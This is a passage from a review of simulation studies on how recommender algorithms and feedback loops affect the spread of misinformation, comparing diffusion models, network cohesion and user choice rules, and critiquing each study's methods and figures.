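These results only partly match those from the COVID-19 data, where item-based filtering at the usual settings recommended far fewer false items than user-based filtering. Jakobsen and colleagues found the same order in their simulation, where the popularity-based recommender did worst. Pathak and colleagues found little difference between the two methods, but they gave both ten neighbours. User-based filtering also did well on the COVID-19 data at that setting, so the conflict may be due more to tuning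 than to item-based filtering itself.

### Two ways to model a cascade

In the second experiment, Pathak and colleagues found, for each fake, the users whose top-ten list included it. The design assumes that all of these users share the fake, so they are the "seeds" who start the cascade. A diffusion model then determined which other users passed it on. The researchers ran each simulation 100 times and reported the expected spread, the average percentage of users who had shared the fake by the end, including the seeds.

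Two of their diffusion models are standard in network research. In the independent cascade model, a user who has just shared an item gets one chance to influence each follower, and each chance is independent of the others. In the linear threshold model, each account a user follows has a weight, and the user shares the item once the combined weight of the accounts that have shared it reaches the user's personal threshold.

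To see the difference, suppose user C follows only users A and B. The probability and the weight are both usually one divided by the number of accounts a user follows, which is 1/2 for C. Thresholds are usually random numbers between 0 and 1.

- If only A shares the item, the models agree. In the independent cascade model, A has a 1/2 chance of influencing C. In the linear threshold model, the combined weight is 1/2, which reaches C's threshold half the time.
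- If A and B both share it, C fails to share under independent cascade only if both attempts fail. The chance that C shares is therefore 1 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4. Under linear threshold the combined weight is 1, which reaches any threshold, so C is certain to share.

In general, if C follows d accounts and k of them have shared the item, the chance that C shares it is

independent cascade: 1 − (1 − 1/d)^k

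linear threshold: k/d

With the same seeds and weights, an item is never more likely to reach a user under independent cascade than under linear threshold, so its expected spread through the whole network is never larger either. Under linear threshold, the chance that an item reaches a user is found by multiplying the weights along each route from a seed to that user and adding the results. Under independent cascade, that sum is only an upper limit, because two routes can succeed at once and still produce only one new sharer.

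Pathak and colleagues found that fake news spread further under the independent cascade model than under the linear threshold model. With user-based filtering, it reached 54.6% of users under independent cascade and 13.9% under linear threshold on the PolitiFact dataset, and 41.6% and 1.8% on HealthStory. They explain that users have more chances to be influenced when each account they follow acts independently, but this cannot produce the gap under the settings they describe as usual. The simulations probably used different thresholds or probabilities, but the paper does not report them.

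Their third model, node profile threshold, extends the linear threshold rule with a second test that compares the item with what the user shared before. As published, the test makes users less likely to share an item that resembles their past ones. This is the opposite of the stated aim, but it may be an error in the description. The model also makes 0.1% of users adopt the fake item spontaneously at every step.

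### Fewer fakes on the lists, but a wider spread

These are the expected spreads, in percent of users:

| Recommender | PolitiFact: linear threshold | PolitiFact: independent cascade | PolitiFact: node profile | HealthStory: linear threshold | HealthStory: independent cascade | HealthStory: node profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity-based | 52.4 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 28.0 | 46.0 | 54.5 |
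| Trust-based | 36.0 | 64.3 | 60.5 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Matrix factorisation | 14.9 | 56.3 | 51.3 | 1.9 | 40.8 | 38.1 |
| User-based | 13.9 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 1.8 | 41.6 | 38.2 |
| Item-based | 12.0 | 52.4 | 50.9 | 1.8 | 38.4 | 38.2 |
| Content-based | 7.3 | 48.0 | 50.3 | 1.7 | 36.7 | 38.1 |

On PolitiFact, the popularity-based recommender listed fewer fake stories than collaborative filtering but spread them most widely. The trust-based recommender also listed fewer than collaborative filtering but spread them more widely, and on HealthStory they reached almost everyone.

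The difference arises because the popularity-based recommender shows the same few fake stories to a large part of the population, while collaborative filtering shows different people different ones, so each cascade starts from only a few seeds. Pathak and colleagues report 417 seeds for the popularity-based recommender on PolitiFact, apparently as an average per fake story. That is 41% of all users, so most of the 52.4% spread under linear threshold was in place before users influenced each other. In HealthStory, the trust-based recommender had 5,256 seeds, or 97% of users, so diffusion contributed very little to the 99% spread.

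The two experiments also measure different things, the first how much misinformation a user is shown and the second how far a typical fake spreads. Suppose recommender A shows each of five fakes to 400 users, and recommender B shows each of 200 fakes to 20 users. B recommends fakes 4,000 times and A only 2,000, but the average fake spreads further under A. With ten places on each of 1,028 lists, the popularity-based recommender could show at most 24 fakes to 417 people each. The wide spread measured for it therefore reflects only a small number of the 322 fakes in the data.

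The better measure depends on the harm. The spread of a single item is better when the danger is one false claim that most of a population hears, such as a fake cure during an epidemic. The number of false items on people's recommendation lists is better for judging how much of their reading is false, and by that measure popularity-based recommendation does relatively well on PolitiFact.

Pathak and colleagues also measured how much superspreaders contribute to the spread of fake items. They define a superspreader as a user for whom at least 60% of shared items were fake, regardless of how many people the user reached. This definition covers 636 of the 1,028 PolitiFact users but only 92 of the 5,406 in HealthStory. The researchers removed each group of users from the seeds and recorded how much the spread fell. Superspreaders contributed more on PolitiFact and other users contributed more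 on HealthStory, even after the researchers divided each group's contribution by its size. A platform that could identify superspreaders might therefore give them a different recommender, and the researchers suggest a content-based one. But the benefit would depend on how common superspreaders are, and the PolitiFact sample almost certainly overrepresents them.

### Does the recommender matter more than the diffusion model?

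Pathak and colleagues conclude that the choice of recommender affects the spread of misinformation more than the choice of diffusion model does. Their conclusion holds for the ranking of the recommenders but not for the size of the spread.

The popularity-based and trust-based recommenders spread the most misinformation under all three diffusion models in both datasets, and the content-based recommender spreads the least of the six in the table. Only the order in the middle of the ranking changes, and the differences there are often below one percentage point.

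The size of the spread, however, depends heavily on the diffusion model. Replacing linear threshold with independent cascade on PolitiFact increases the spread of fakes by about 41 percentage points for each of the four recommenders at the bottom of the table. Under independent cascade, the largest difference between any two recommenders is about 25 points. User-based filtering under independent cascade spreads fakes further than the popularity-based recommender does under linear threshold, 54.6% against 52.4%.

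Replacing a popularity-based recommender with a content-based one reduces the spread of misinformation in the PolitiFact data by 86% under the linear threshold model, 34% under independent cascade, and 28% under node profile threshold. The content-based recommender does better under all three models, but the change would come close to solving the problem only under linear threshold.

The node profile results also show how a diffusion model can hide a recommender's effect. On HealthStory, four recommenders produce spreads between 38.1% and 38.2%. The node profile model spreads fakes to 20 times as many people as linear threshold does, even though it adds a condition for sharing and should therefore spread them less. The extra sharers almost certainly come from spontaneous adoption, which doesn't depend on recommendations. If so, the length of the simulation would matter more than which of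 the four recommenders it used.

The three models' agreement on the ranking is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all begin with the same seeds, and a recommender that starts with 41% of the population is hard to overtake. None of them tests the assumption that every recommendation of a fake leads to a share. If people ignored most recommendations from strangers but trusted those that matched their interests, the popularity-based recommender would lose more seeds than the content-based one.

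### Recommenders and networks of disinformation accounts

*The Role of Recommendation Algorithms in the Formation of Disinformation Networks*, by Muñoz, Barba-Rojas and colleagues, looks instead at the connections a recommender creates. It uses tweets from Spanish-speaking Twitter, dated from 2019 to August 2022, by 275 accounts that the researchers class as disinformation actors, based on fact-checking sites, and 275 accounts of journalists. The researchers labelled accounts rather than posts, so an accurate post by a disinformation actor counts as disinformation. This is cruder than labelling posts, but it allowed them to use millions of tweets that no fact-checker had examined.

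The researchers divided the data into weeks. For each week, they trained twelve recommenders on part of that week's tweets and those of the two weeks before. Each user received ten recommendations, and a simulated user decided which to retweet. Posts higher in the list were more likely to be retweeted, regardless of what they said. The simulated retweets formed a network with a link from one account to another whenever the first retweeted the second. To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the simulated retweets with real ones they had held back.

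They judged how well each network would carry disinformation mainly by how cohesive it was. Density is the number of links divided by the number possible. Efficiency is higher when most accounts can reach each other in a few steps. The figures below for these two measures cover the disinformation accounts only, for seven of the twelve recommenders:

| Recommender | What it uses | Accuracy | Efficiency | Density |
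|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | Meaning of the words in posts | 21.1% | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| ConsisRec | Social links, favouring consistent neighbours | 20.3% | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| NeuMF | Neural version of matrix factorisation | 19.8% | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| LIWC | Psychological and linguistic categories of words | 17.8% | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| DeepRank | Text and links together | 8.3% | 0.055 | 0.007 |
| User-based filtering | Similar users | 4.3% | 0.061 | 0.006 |
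| Random | Nothing | 3.7% | 0.059 | 0.005 |

Muñoz and colleagues consider DeepRank and Word2Vec the most dangerous recommenders because both produce cohesive disinformation networks and are reasonably accurate. They conclude that more accurate recommenders tend to produce more cohesive networks, though they call the trade-off partial.

The study's own figures do not show a general relationship between a recommender's accuracy and the density or efficiency of the network it produces. Across all twelve recommenders, accuracy has a correlation of about 0.05 with density and about −0.17 with efficiency, and with so few cases neither is distinguishable from zero. User-based filtering, which is barely more accurate than chance, produces the most efficient network, while LIWC, the fourth most accurate, produces the least efficient. LIWC also creates the fewest links from journalists to disinformation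 accounts, 1,290 compared with 3,225 under random recommendation.

The random baseline also complicates the argument. Random recommendation produces a more efficient disinformation network than every other recommender except user-based filtering. Its network is as dense as Word2Vec's and slightly easier to cross. Random links connect distant parts of any network well, so high efficiency alone does not show that a recommender has helped disinformation actors find each other.

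The cohesion figures also lack a comparison with the journalists' own network, so a recommender that made every community more cohesive would appear to favour disinformation even if it didn't. There is better evidence that recommenders with similar accuracy can produce very different networks. ConsisRec is nearly as accurate as Word2Vec, but its network is about a quarter less efficient, so a platform may be able to weaken disinformation networks without losing much accuracy.

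### Reactions that the recommender never sees

In these studies, the recommender does not learn from the reactions it causes, except in one extra round of retraining by Fernández and colleagues, described in the next section. Fernández and colleagues' main test ends when each user has received a list. Muñoz and colleagues simulate retweets every week, but train the next week's recommender on the real tweets again. Bellogín and Deldjoo note that researchers could use resampled data to study feedback loops only if it preserved the order in which people shared things.

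Pathak and colleagues come closest to modelling feedback, because they simulate cascades that produce new shares, but they don't add those shares to the data the recommender uses. On PolitiFact, a fake story promoted by the popularity-based recommender reaches about 540 to 750 sharers, depending on the diffusion model, while the average item in the dataset has 37. If the new shares were added to the data, the story would rise to the top of the next list for almost everyone who had not yet shared it. A content-based recommender would instead offer more stories like it to the people who had shared it.

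## What changes when the recommender and its users respond to each other over time?

On a live platform, a list of recommendations is one turn of a cycle. At each time step t:

```
model(t)     = what the recommender learns from record(t - 1)
exposure(t)  = the items that model(t) picks for each user
behaviour(t) = users' choices, given exposure(t) and their own preferences
record(t)    = record(t - 1) + behaviour(t)
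```

What users see at step t therefore depends on what they did up to step t − 1, which depended on what the recommender had shown them earlier. A static evaluation runs only the first two lines, and only once. In *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation*, Adomavicius and Leitner (2021) argue that most recommender research is static in this way and so misses effects that appear only over time, such as a music service steadily reinforcing artists who are already successful.

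The feedback loop runs only if users act on the recommendations and the recommender learns from what they do. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) control the first condition with an adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommended list rather than choosing independently. The loop breaks if the adoption rate is zero or the recommender is never retrained.

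### Two equal posts, unequal results

Suppose a platform has two equally appealing posts, A and B, each with one click. The recommender shows each new user one of them, with probability equal to that post's share of past clicks. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, after a version in which someone draws a coloured ball at random from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour.

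The next click is equally likely to go to either post. If A gets it, A has two of the three clicks and a 2/3 chance of getting the one after. The chance that the next three clicks go A, A, B is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The orders A, B, A and B, A, A have the same probability, so A has a 1/4 chance of getting exactly two of the three. It also has a 1/4 chance of getting none, one or all of them. In general, the probability that A gets exactly k of the next n clicks is

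C(n, k) × k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible orders and the fraction is the probability of each order. The result doesn't depend on k. A's long-run share of clicks is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In half of all runs, one post ends up with at least 75% of the clicks, and in a fifth of them it has at least 90%.

If the recommender had instead shown the two posts equally often, A's share after 1,000 clicks would almost always lie between 47% and 53%. Someone who looks at the clicks at only one point in time could find a 90:10 split and wrongly conclude that users much prefer one post. Waiting longer wouldn't correct the mistake, because each new click moves the share less than the last, and the split settles wherever the early clicks happened to push it.

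The urn also separates two advantages that misinformation might have. A head start in clicks only improves its odds of finishing ahead, whereas a small but lasting advantage in appeal eventually decides the outcome. If a false post starts with 1.5 clicks to a true post's 1.0, the same head start as in the simulation by Jakobsen and colleagues, its long-run share averages 60% and it finishes ahead about 65% of the time. If instead the posts start level, but users are 50% more likely to click the false one whenever they see it, its share tends towards 100% regardless of which post gets the early clicks. By the time the false post has 1,000 clicks, the true post typically has about 100.

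Real recommenders differ from the urn. One that always showed the leading post would be more extreme, because the first click would decide which post stayed in the lead. The urn also leaves out that posts age, users change their tastes and the accounts they follow, and creators learn what the platform rewards. These processes run at different speeds, and a simulation can include some without the others.

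### Content ages

Posts never leave the urn, so an advantage gained by early luck persists. On X, according to Muñoz and colleagues, a post typically lasts about a day, although a viral one can last longer, so their study proceeds week by week. Even so, they drew three-quarters of the posts available for recommendation from earlier weeks, and most of these would already have stopped circulating on X.

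Ageing limits how much any single post can gain from the feedback loop, but an author who wins followers with one lucky post can keep them. Ageing also determines whether a recommender can learn about a post in time, because collaborative filtering cannot recommend a post until someone has engaged with it and the system has processed that engagement. Barlacchi and colleagues retrain their recommenders once a month, which is reasonable for the household products and musical artists in their data. If posts lasted only a day, a recommender retrained monthly would always learn about them too late to recommend them.

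### The recommender retrains

Chaney and colleagues compared a recommender that trains once with one that keeps retraining. In their simulation, 100 users each choose one item per step, ten new items arrive per step, and users' tastes never change. In the single-training version, users choose among new items for 50 steps, the recommender trains on those choices, and the simulation runs for another 50 steps. In the repeated-training version, the recommender starts after ten steps and retrains at each of the remaining 90. (The paper gives the length of a run as 1,000 steps, but both schedules add up to 100.)

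When the recommenders were trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under an ideal recommender, but the difference then faded. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made choices more alike than the ideal one did, and the difference kept growing, but users did not get better items. The simulation kept users' tastes fixed, so their choices converged without any change in what they liked. This could matter for misinformation because a false post can reach more people when everyone sees the same things, but none of the items in the simulation is false.

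The comparison is close to switching retraining on and off, but the repeated version also gives the recommender much less data to start with and runs it for almost twice as long. The recommender that trains only once can offer only items that existed when it trained, and users never choose the same item twice, so they may run out of its best suggestions, which alone could make the effect fade. Winecoff and colleagues rebuilt the simulation and found that the results also depend on how similarity is measured.

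In *Consumption and Performance*, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the more their simulated users relied on recommendations, the less varied later recommendations became and the more slowly the system's predictions improved. This is probably because a recommender learns little about items it doesn't show. Users who combined personalised recommendations with popularity-based ones did better and found more relevant items over time. This did not happen when users relied on popularity alone.

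Neither simulation contains misinformation. Fernández and colleagues made a small test with real false claims, using the version of their COVID-19 data in which misinformation makes up about 20% of users' records. They assumed that every user accepted the top three recommendations, added those items to the records, and trained the recommenders again. The table shows the percentage of false items in the top ten:

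| | Matrix factorisation | User-based |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 98.4 | 21.3 |
| Second round, if users had accepted user-based recommendations | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| Second round, if users had accepted matrix factorisation's recommendations | 98.8 | 76.2 |

Another round of recommendations and user responses raised the share of false items in user-based filtering's recommendations by two-thirds. This was partly because it ranked false items near the top of the list, where they made up 33% of the first five places. The previous recommender had an even larger effect. User-based filtering recommended more than twice as much misinformation when it learned from behaviour shaped by matrix factorisation. A platform that switches to a safer algorithm may therefore have to wait for the old one's effects to fade, or train the new one on older data.

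Fernández and colleagues write that misinformation would increase steadily with each cycle, but matrix factorisation recommended less of it after a round of user-based filtering than before. The size of the changes also depends heavily on the assumption that everyone accepts three recommendations, which is a large addition to the average record of only about 11 items in this version of the data.

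### A decline over time needs a baseline too

Barlacchi and colleagues make the strongest claim that time overturns static results. They trained eight recommenders on real Amazon purchases and Last.fm music listening histories, then simulated two years of further choices by 1,021 shoppers and 366 listeners. Each simulated day, a user chose as many items as the real person had chosen that day.

Individual diversity fell over the two years under every recommender. At the end of that period, users who relied more on recommendations generally had more varied consumption than those who relied on them less, especially on Last.fm, but the study concludes that this apparent gain is illusory.

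The conclusion does not follow from the simulation. Diversity fell at every adoption rate tested, even when users took no recommendations, so the recommender can't be the whole cause. A more likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which draws 40% of the options from what the user already consumes most. The diversity measure also covers each user's whole history, in which repeat choices accumulate. Comparing users with and without the recommender at the same date isolates its effect, and by that comparison it made individual consumption more varied.

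The results for the whole population are better evidence of a feedback effect. On Amazon, purchases became more concentrated over time, and did so faster when users relied more on recommendations. With one recommender, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient of purchases across items (0 if all items sell equally, close to 1 if a few items account for nearly all purchases) was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. Changes on Last.fm were much smaller, so the same feedback loop can have quite different effects in different settings.

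### Users change whom they follow

Recommenders that suggest accounts rather than posts change the network through which later posts travel. Tommasel and Menczer (2022) simulated this in *Do Recommender Systems Make Social Media More Susceptible to Misinformation Spreaders?*, using 20,154 users' tweets about COVID-19 claims. They classed a user as a misinformation spreader if more than half of that user's tweets in the data were fake. By this definition, 41% of users were spreaders in the earlier part of the data, which was used to train the recommenders.

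Each recommender suggested ten accounts to every simulated user. Users accepted all the suggestions one by one, and each new link replaced the user's oldest. After each replacement, a randomly chosen user consulted a fixed number of contacts. If all of them were spreaders, the user became one, and if none were, the user stopped being one. Otherwise the user stayed the same. The researchers ran this process until it settled, 50 times for each recommender.

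| Recommender | Spreaders among recommended accounts | Spreaders among all users at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 38% | 4% |
| Content-based | 37% | 20% |
| Friends of friends | 20% | 37% |
| Popularity-based | 16% | 37% |
| Topological (shared contacts) | 16% | 37% |
| Matrix factorisation | 16% | 37% |
| No recommender (users' real later links) | 18% | 35% |

The static measure and the final outcome almost reverse each other. The two recommenders that suggested the most spreaders left the fewest, and the other four ended close to the result with no recommender. (The published figures for the popularity-based and topological recommenders are identical on five measures, so one set may be a copying error.)

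Tommasel and Menczer explain that spreaders have to be well connected to convert others. Random links scatter them across the network, where they rarely surround anyone. The rule for changing sides also favours whichever group is larger. Suppose that 41% of users are spreaders, and that a user consults three contacts chosen at random and changes sides only if all three are on the other side. The probability that a user is a spreader and stops being one is then 0.41 × 0.59³, or about 8%, while the probability that a user is a non-spreader and becomes a spreader is 0.59 × 0.41³, or about 4%. Conversions away from misinformation are therefore about twice as likely, and the ratio grows as the number of spreaders falls. If 59% of users were spreaders, random links would help misinformation take over. Tommasel and Menczer acknowledge that swapping the groups would reverse the effect.

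The real users also moved in the opposite direction from the simulated ones. When the researchers classified people by their tweets over the whole period, 80% were spreaders. Some of that increase may come from having more tweets per person, but the simulation based on users' real later links ended with 35% spreaders. The study is good evidence that counting the spreaders a recommender suggests can mislead, but only weak support for using random suggestions to protect a platform.

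### Creators learn what travels

In all these simulations, the recommender has no effect on what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this leaves out an important effect of ranking. People see which messages spread in ranked feeds and adjust what they post, which gradually changes the supply of content for everyone. Experiments that change a few users' feeds for a few months could therefore find little effect on beliefs even if ranking does serious damage in the long run.

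An example with invented numbers shows how the effect could build up. Suppose that 10% of posts are false, that a false post gets 1.5 times as much exposure as a true one, and that creators shift their output in proportion to the exposure each kind received. The ratio of false to true posts then grows by half in every round, so the false share rises from 10% to 14% after one round, 27% after three and 56% after six. A static evaluation would measure the factor of 1.5 correctly but miss most of the harm. Real creators also have other reasons to post and reputations to protect, which this example leaves out.

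Clementson's article is a commentary and does not measure the effect, but some evidence indicates that creators respond to recommenders. Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, cite simulations in which creators neglected by a recommender have an incentive to adapt their content to it. They also cite interviews and similar studies in which creators report prioritising what they think the algorithm favours over what they would like to make. This supports the idea that ranking changes what people post, but not specifically that it makes them post more falsehoods.

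The table shows which of these processes each study includes:

| Study | Content ages | Recommender learns from its own effects | Tastes or links change | Creators adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Fernández and colleagues | No | For one extra round | No | No |
| Muñoz and colleagues | Yes | No, it retrains on real tweets | No | No |
| Tommasel and Menczer | No | No | Yes | No |
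| Chaney and colleagues | New items arrive, old ones keep their appeal | Yes | No | No |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | No | Yes | Partly, habits build up | No |
| Jakobsen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Can a static test still pick the best recommender?

In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues examined whether static tests are still useful for choosing a recommender when it and its users respond to each other. They measured the accuracy of eleven recommenders on a fixed set of ratings. They then ran each one in six simulated environments, where it retrained during the run, and recorded how highly users rated the items it recommended.

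Static accuracy predicted simulated performance in all six environments. Among recommenders that were already accurate, though, further gains in accuracy did little or nothing to raise users' ratings.

Some recommenders did not fit the pattern, and the researchers could find out why by changing one part of the simulation at a time. In the static test, a popularity-based recommender (here, one that shows everyone the items with the highest average rating) did about as poorly as random choice. In an environment where people come to like the topics they see often, it did much better than random. When the researchers switched off this change in tastes and kept everything else the same, it again did no better than random. It had succeeded by changing its users' tastes, with average interest in two of the topics rising from about 3 to above 4.5 on a five-point scale. On a real platform, satisfaction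 data alone would not show whether a recommender had changed what people wanted or had found out what they already wanted.

These tests favoured static evaluation in two ways. The researchers picked the initial ratings at random, whereas a real log contains mostly items that an earlier recommender showed. Most environments also began with 100,000 ratings. When Krauth and colleagues started with only 1,000, a version of matrix factorisation that had been among the best performed worse than a simpler version. Platforms have little data on new posts, including misinformation about breaking news.

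The study also measured how much users liked their recommendations, not how many of them were false. A static test might rank recommenders correctly for satisfaction but wrongly for misinformation. Tommasel and Menczer's results show that measures of exposure can be badly wrong.

### Does time explain the disagreement over item-based filtering?

Jakobsen and colleagues found that item-based filtering was among the best recommenders at limiting misinformation, but Pathak and colleagues, who used fixed datasets, found that it recommended significantly more fake news than content-based or popularity-based methods. Jakobsen and colleagues point out that their model includes feedback, while most earlier studies did not. In their simulation, item-based filtering recommended slightly less misinformation over time. They suggest that the recommender learned to distinguish good content from bad as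 it collected more data.

Fernández and colleagues had already found item-based filtering to be relatively safe in a static test, so the result doesn't require a feedback loop, which counts against time as the main explanation. Their second round of training might have shown how feedback affects item-based filtering, but they ran it only for matrix factorisation and user-based filtering.

The studies also agree more than the contrast suggests. The spread of fakes in the PolitiFact tests by Pathak and colleagues and the infection rates in the simulation both rank content-based recommendation best, followed by item-based, user-based and popularity-based. The conflict is over what the lists contain, and there the studies differ in almost every other respect as well:

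- More than half of the shares in the PolitiFact data are of fakes, while 10% of the posts in the simulation are false at the start.
- Pathak and colleagues used real news stories. Jakobsen and colleagues used artificial posts and gave the false ones a head start.
- The real network has about three follow links per user, and the simulated one has six.
- Pathak and colleagues assumed that everyone whose recommendations include a fake shares it, whereas the simulated agents decide for themselves.

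The agents' decision rule may be especially important. In the simulation, agents engage with posts mainly because of their topic, so posts with the same audience tend to be about the same thing. Item-based filtering treats such posts as similar, which makes it an indirect form of content-based recommendation, and the two methods had nearly identical infection rates. But real people who share one fake story may well share others on different subjects. If so, fake stories tend to have the same audience even when their topics differ, and item-based filtering will lead people from one to the next.

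This account is incomplete, because user-based filtering learns from the same record and did about as badly as random choice in the simulation. It still fits the evidence better than the idea that the recommender learned to recognise quality, since the record's only information about quality is who engaged with what. The slight fall over time could also come from having more data, whether or not recommendations had influenced that data.

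### A cleaner test

To find out what feedback contributes, a researcher would have to hold everything else fixed and change only what the recommender learns from. The same agents, network and posts would go into every run, with the posts written in advance so that no version gets a different supply. Each recommender would then run in three versions:

| Version | What the recommender learns from | What it includes |
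|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The record up to the start, once | No new data, no feedback |
| Fresh data | New behaviour by a copy of the population that sees random recommendations | New data, no feedback |
| Full loop | New behaviour by the users it serves | New data and feedback |

Comparing the frozen and fresh-data versions shows the effect of new data, and comparing the fresh-data version with the full loop shows the effect of feedback. A simple on/off switch would mix these effects. It would also put collaborative filtering at an unfair disadvantage in the frozen version, because a recommender trained only once could never recommend posts that appeared later. One solution is to let all three versions recommend only posts that existed at the start.

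Time would explain the disagreement only if item-based filtering did worse than content-based recommendation in the frozen version and as well or better in the full loop. If it did equally well in both, the data or the agent rule would have to explain the disagreement. The researcher could then replace the artificial posts and tastes with the PolitiFact records and repeat the comparison. Much of the software already exists, since Lucherini and colleagues included both single and repeated training when they rebuilt the simulation by Chaney and colleagues in their own open tool. None of the studies discussed here includes such a test on misinformation.

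### Which static findings have held up?

The finding that content-based recommendation works well has held up best. This method limited the spread of misinformation best in both the static tests by Pathak and colleagues and the simulation by Jakobsen and colleagues. However, the evidence that it keeps working over time comes from only one model, in which false posts may cluster around a few topics.

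The finding that popularity-based recommendation spreads individual fakes most widely has also held up, partly because Jakobsen and colleagues gave false posts a head start. The urn model gives a reason to expect the same result wherever users are even slightly more likely to click on misinformation than on the truth, because feedback amplifies a lasting advantage.

Feedback between recommenders and users has generally changed how much misinformation algorithms recommend more than it has changed how they rank against each other. After a second round of training on its own results, user-based filtering still recommended far less misinformation than matrix factorisation did, but the false share of its recommendations had risen from 21% to 36%. A static test would have correctly identified the better algorithm but underestimated how much misinformation its users would soon see.

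## How much do the results depend on the rules given to simulated users?

The same recommender can promote extreme content or hold it back, depending on how simulated users choose from its recommendations. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) showed this in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, using a small model they built to explain conflicting research on YouTube.

Several teams audited YouTube with scripted accounts and found that watching videos about misinformation or pseudoscience led the site to recommend more of them. Other teams studied records of what real people watched. They found that viewers often reached extreme videos from other websites, and that such videos were uncommon in long sessions driven by recommendations. Together, these findings raise the question of why the algorithm, if it favours this content, doesn't drive people's consumption of it.

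### One recommender, two ways of choosing

The model has 600 users, ordered from the most left-wing to the most right-wing, and 600 items in five topics: 75 far left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far right. A utility matrix gives the value of each item j to each user i:

m_ij = h_j × C(600, i) × B(i + α_j, 600 − i + β_j) / B(α_j, β_j)

Here C(600, i) is a binomial coefficient and B is the beta function. The parameters α and β determine where on the political scale a topic appeals and how narrowly, and h determines its total appeal. Centre items appeal moderately to nearly everyone, while far-right items appeal strongly to a few users at one end. With the published parameters, the far right is the favourite topic of only about 50 of the 600 users. To a user in the exact middle, a centre item appeals about 3,000 times as much as a far-right one.

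The recommender uses user-based collaborative filtering. It finds the ten users whose records most resemble user i's and scores each item by

score(i, j) = Σ cos(i, k) × s_kj / Σ cos(i, k)

where both sums run over those ten neighbours, cos(i, k) is the similarity between users i and k, and s_kj is 1 if neighbour k has consumed item j and 0 if not. The score is therefore the share of neighbours who have consumed the item, with closer neighbours counting for more. Each user gets a list of 20 items that are new to that user, and picks one by one of two rules:

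random choice: probability of item j = 1/20

choice by preference: probability of item j = m_ij / (sum of m over the 20 items)

If the user in the middle gets a list with three far-right items and 17 centre ones, the chance of picking a far-right item is 15% under random choice and about 1 in 17,000 under choice by preference.

Each user first builds a record by making about 60 choices according to preference. The researchers then pick a user at random, replace that user's record with a single starting item and follow the next 20 choices. Users who choose at random represent the scripted accounts of an audit, and they start with a random item. Users who choose by preference start with an item from their favourite topic.

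When users chose at random, the recommender showed them more and more far-left and far-right items, whatever item they started with. For users who started with a far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% over the 20 steps. The starting share was roughly what a random draw would give, since 12.5% of the catalogue is far right.

When users chose by preference, the researchers compared their choices with a baseline without a recommender, where each user picks from the whole catalogue in proportion to utility. Whatever their starting topic, users never chose extreme topics more often than in this baseline. Those who started in the centre rarely saw extreme items. Even users whose favourite topic was the far right did not choose it much more often than users who chose at random, although the published parameters imply that they would pick it 30% to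 60% of the time if they could choose freely from the catalogue.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explain that extreme content is niche. A user who clicks regardless of content chooses extreme items as often as they appear, and each of these clicks makes the user's history more similar to those of the few users who like such items. Most users with preferences skip extreme items, so the recommender is less likely to recommend more of them.

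The explanation applies to niche content regardless of its politics or truth. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that harmless niche content, such as videos about Japanese carpentry, could show the same pattern. The explanation therefore covers misinformation only where misinformation is niche. But in the PolitiFact data that Pathak and colleagues used, more than half of all shares were of fake stories. If false posts appeal to most users, letting users choose by preference would help those posts spread.

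Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof, which in mathematics shows that something exists by producing one example. Their simple model, with parameters they consider reasonable, reproduces the findings from both the audits and the viewing records, so the two sets of findings need not contradict each other. The model doesn't establish that YouTube works this way, and they acknowledge that they tested only one set of parameters.

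They also kept preferences fixed, although recommendations can change what people like. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, cite research in which recommendations moved people's ratings closer to the system's predictions. If the simulated users came to like what they often saw, the extreme topics might not stay below the baseline.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that audits are of limited use for measuring radicalisation unless they model how people choose. The same criticism applies to the tests by Pathak and colleagues and by Fernández and colleagues in which simulated users accept recommendations automatically, which is closer to clicking blindly than to choosing by preference.

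### What happens when people disagree?

A rule for choosing posts determines what a simulated user consumes. Models that also represent opinions need a rule of influence, which determines how a user's opinion changes after contact with someone else's. Diffusion models don't need one, because they only track who has received an item. Keijzer and Mäs (2022), in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, note that a person who has seen a fake story can pass it on, but a person who hasn't seen it cannot make someone else unaware of it. When two people hold different opinions, either can influence the other.

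Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Social Influence*, sort most of the rules in the literature into three classes. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and after user A hears from user B,

A's new opinion = A's old opinion + w × (B's opinion − A's old opinion)

The classes differ in the weight w. The table shows what happens if A is at 0.2 and B at 0.8, a gap of 0.6:

| Rule | Weight w | A's new opinion | Typical long-run result |
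|---|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | 0.5 | 0.50 | Everyone agrees |
| Similarity bias | 0.5 if the gap is at most 0.15, otherwise 0 | 0.20 | Several separate clusters |
| Repulsion | 0.5 × (1 − 2 × gap) | 0.14 | Two camps at opposite extremes |

The choice of rule can reverse the predicted effect of a recommender. Keijzer and Mäs describe a 2015 argument by Mäs and Bischofberger about personalisation, which shows users mostly content from like-minded people. In some models, like-minded people become more extreme by giving each other new arguments for the view they share. Personalisation increases polarisation in these models because it produces more of these conversations. In models with repulsion, people become more extreme by reacting against those they strongly disagree with, so personalisation reduces polarisation by keeping such people apart.

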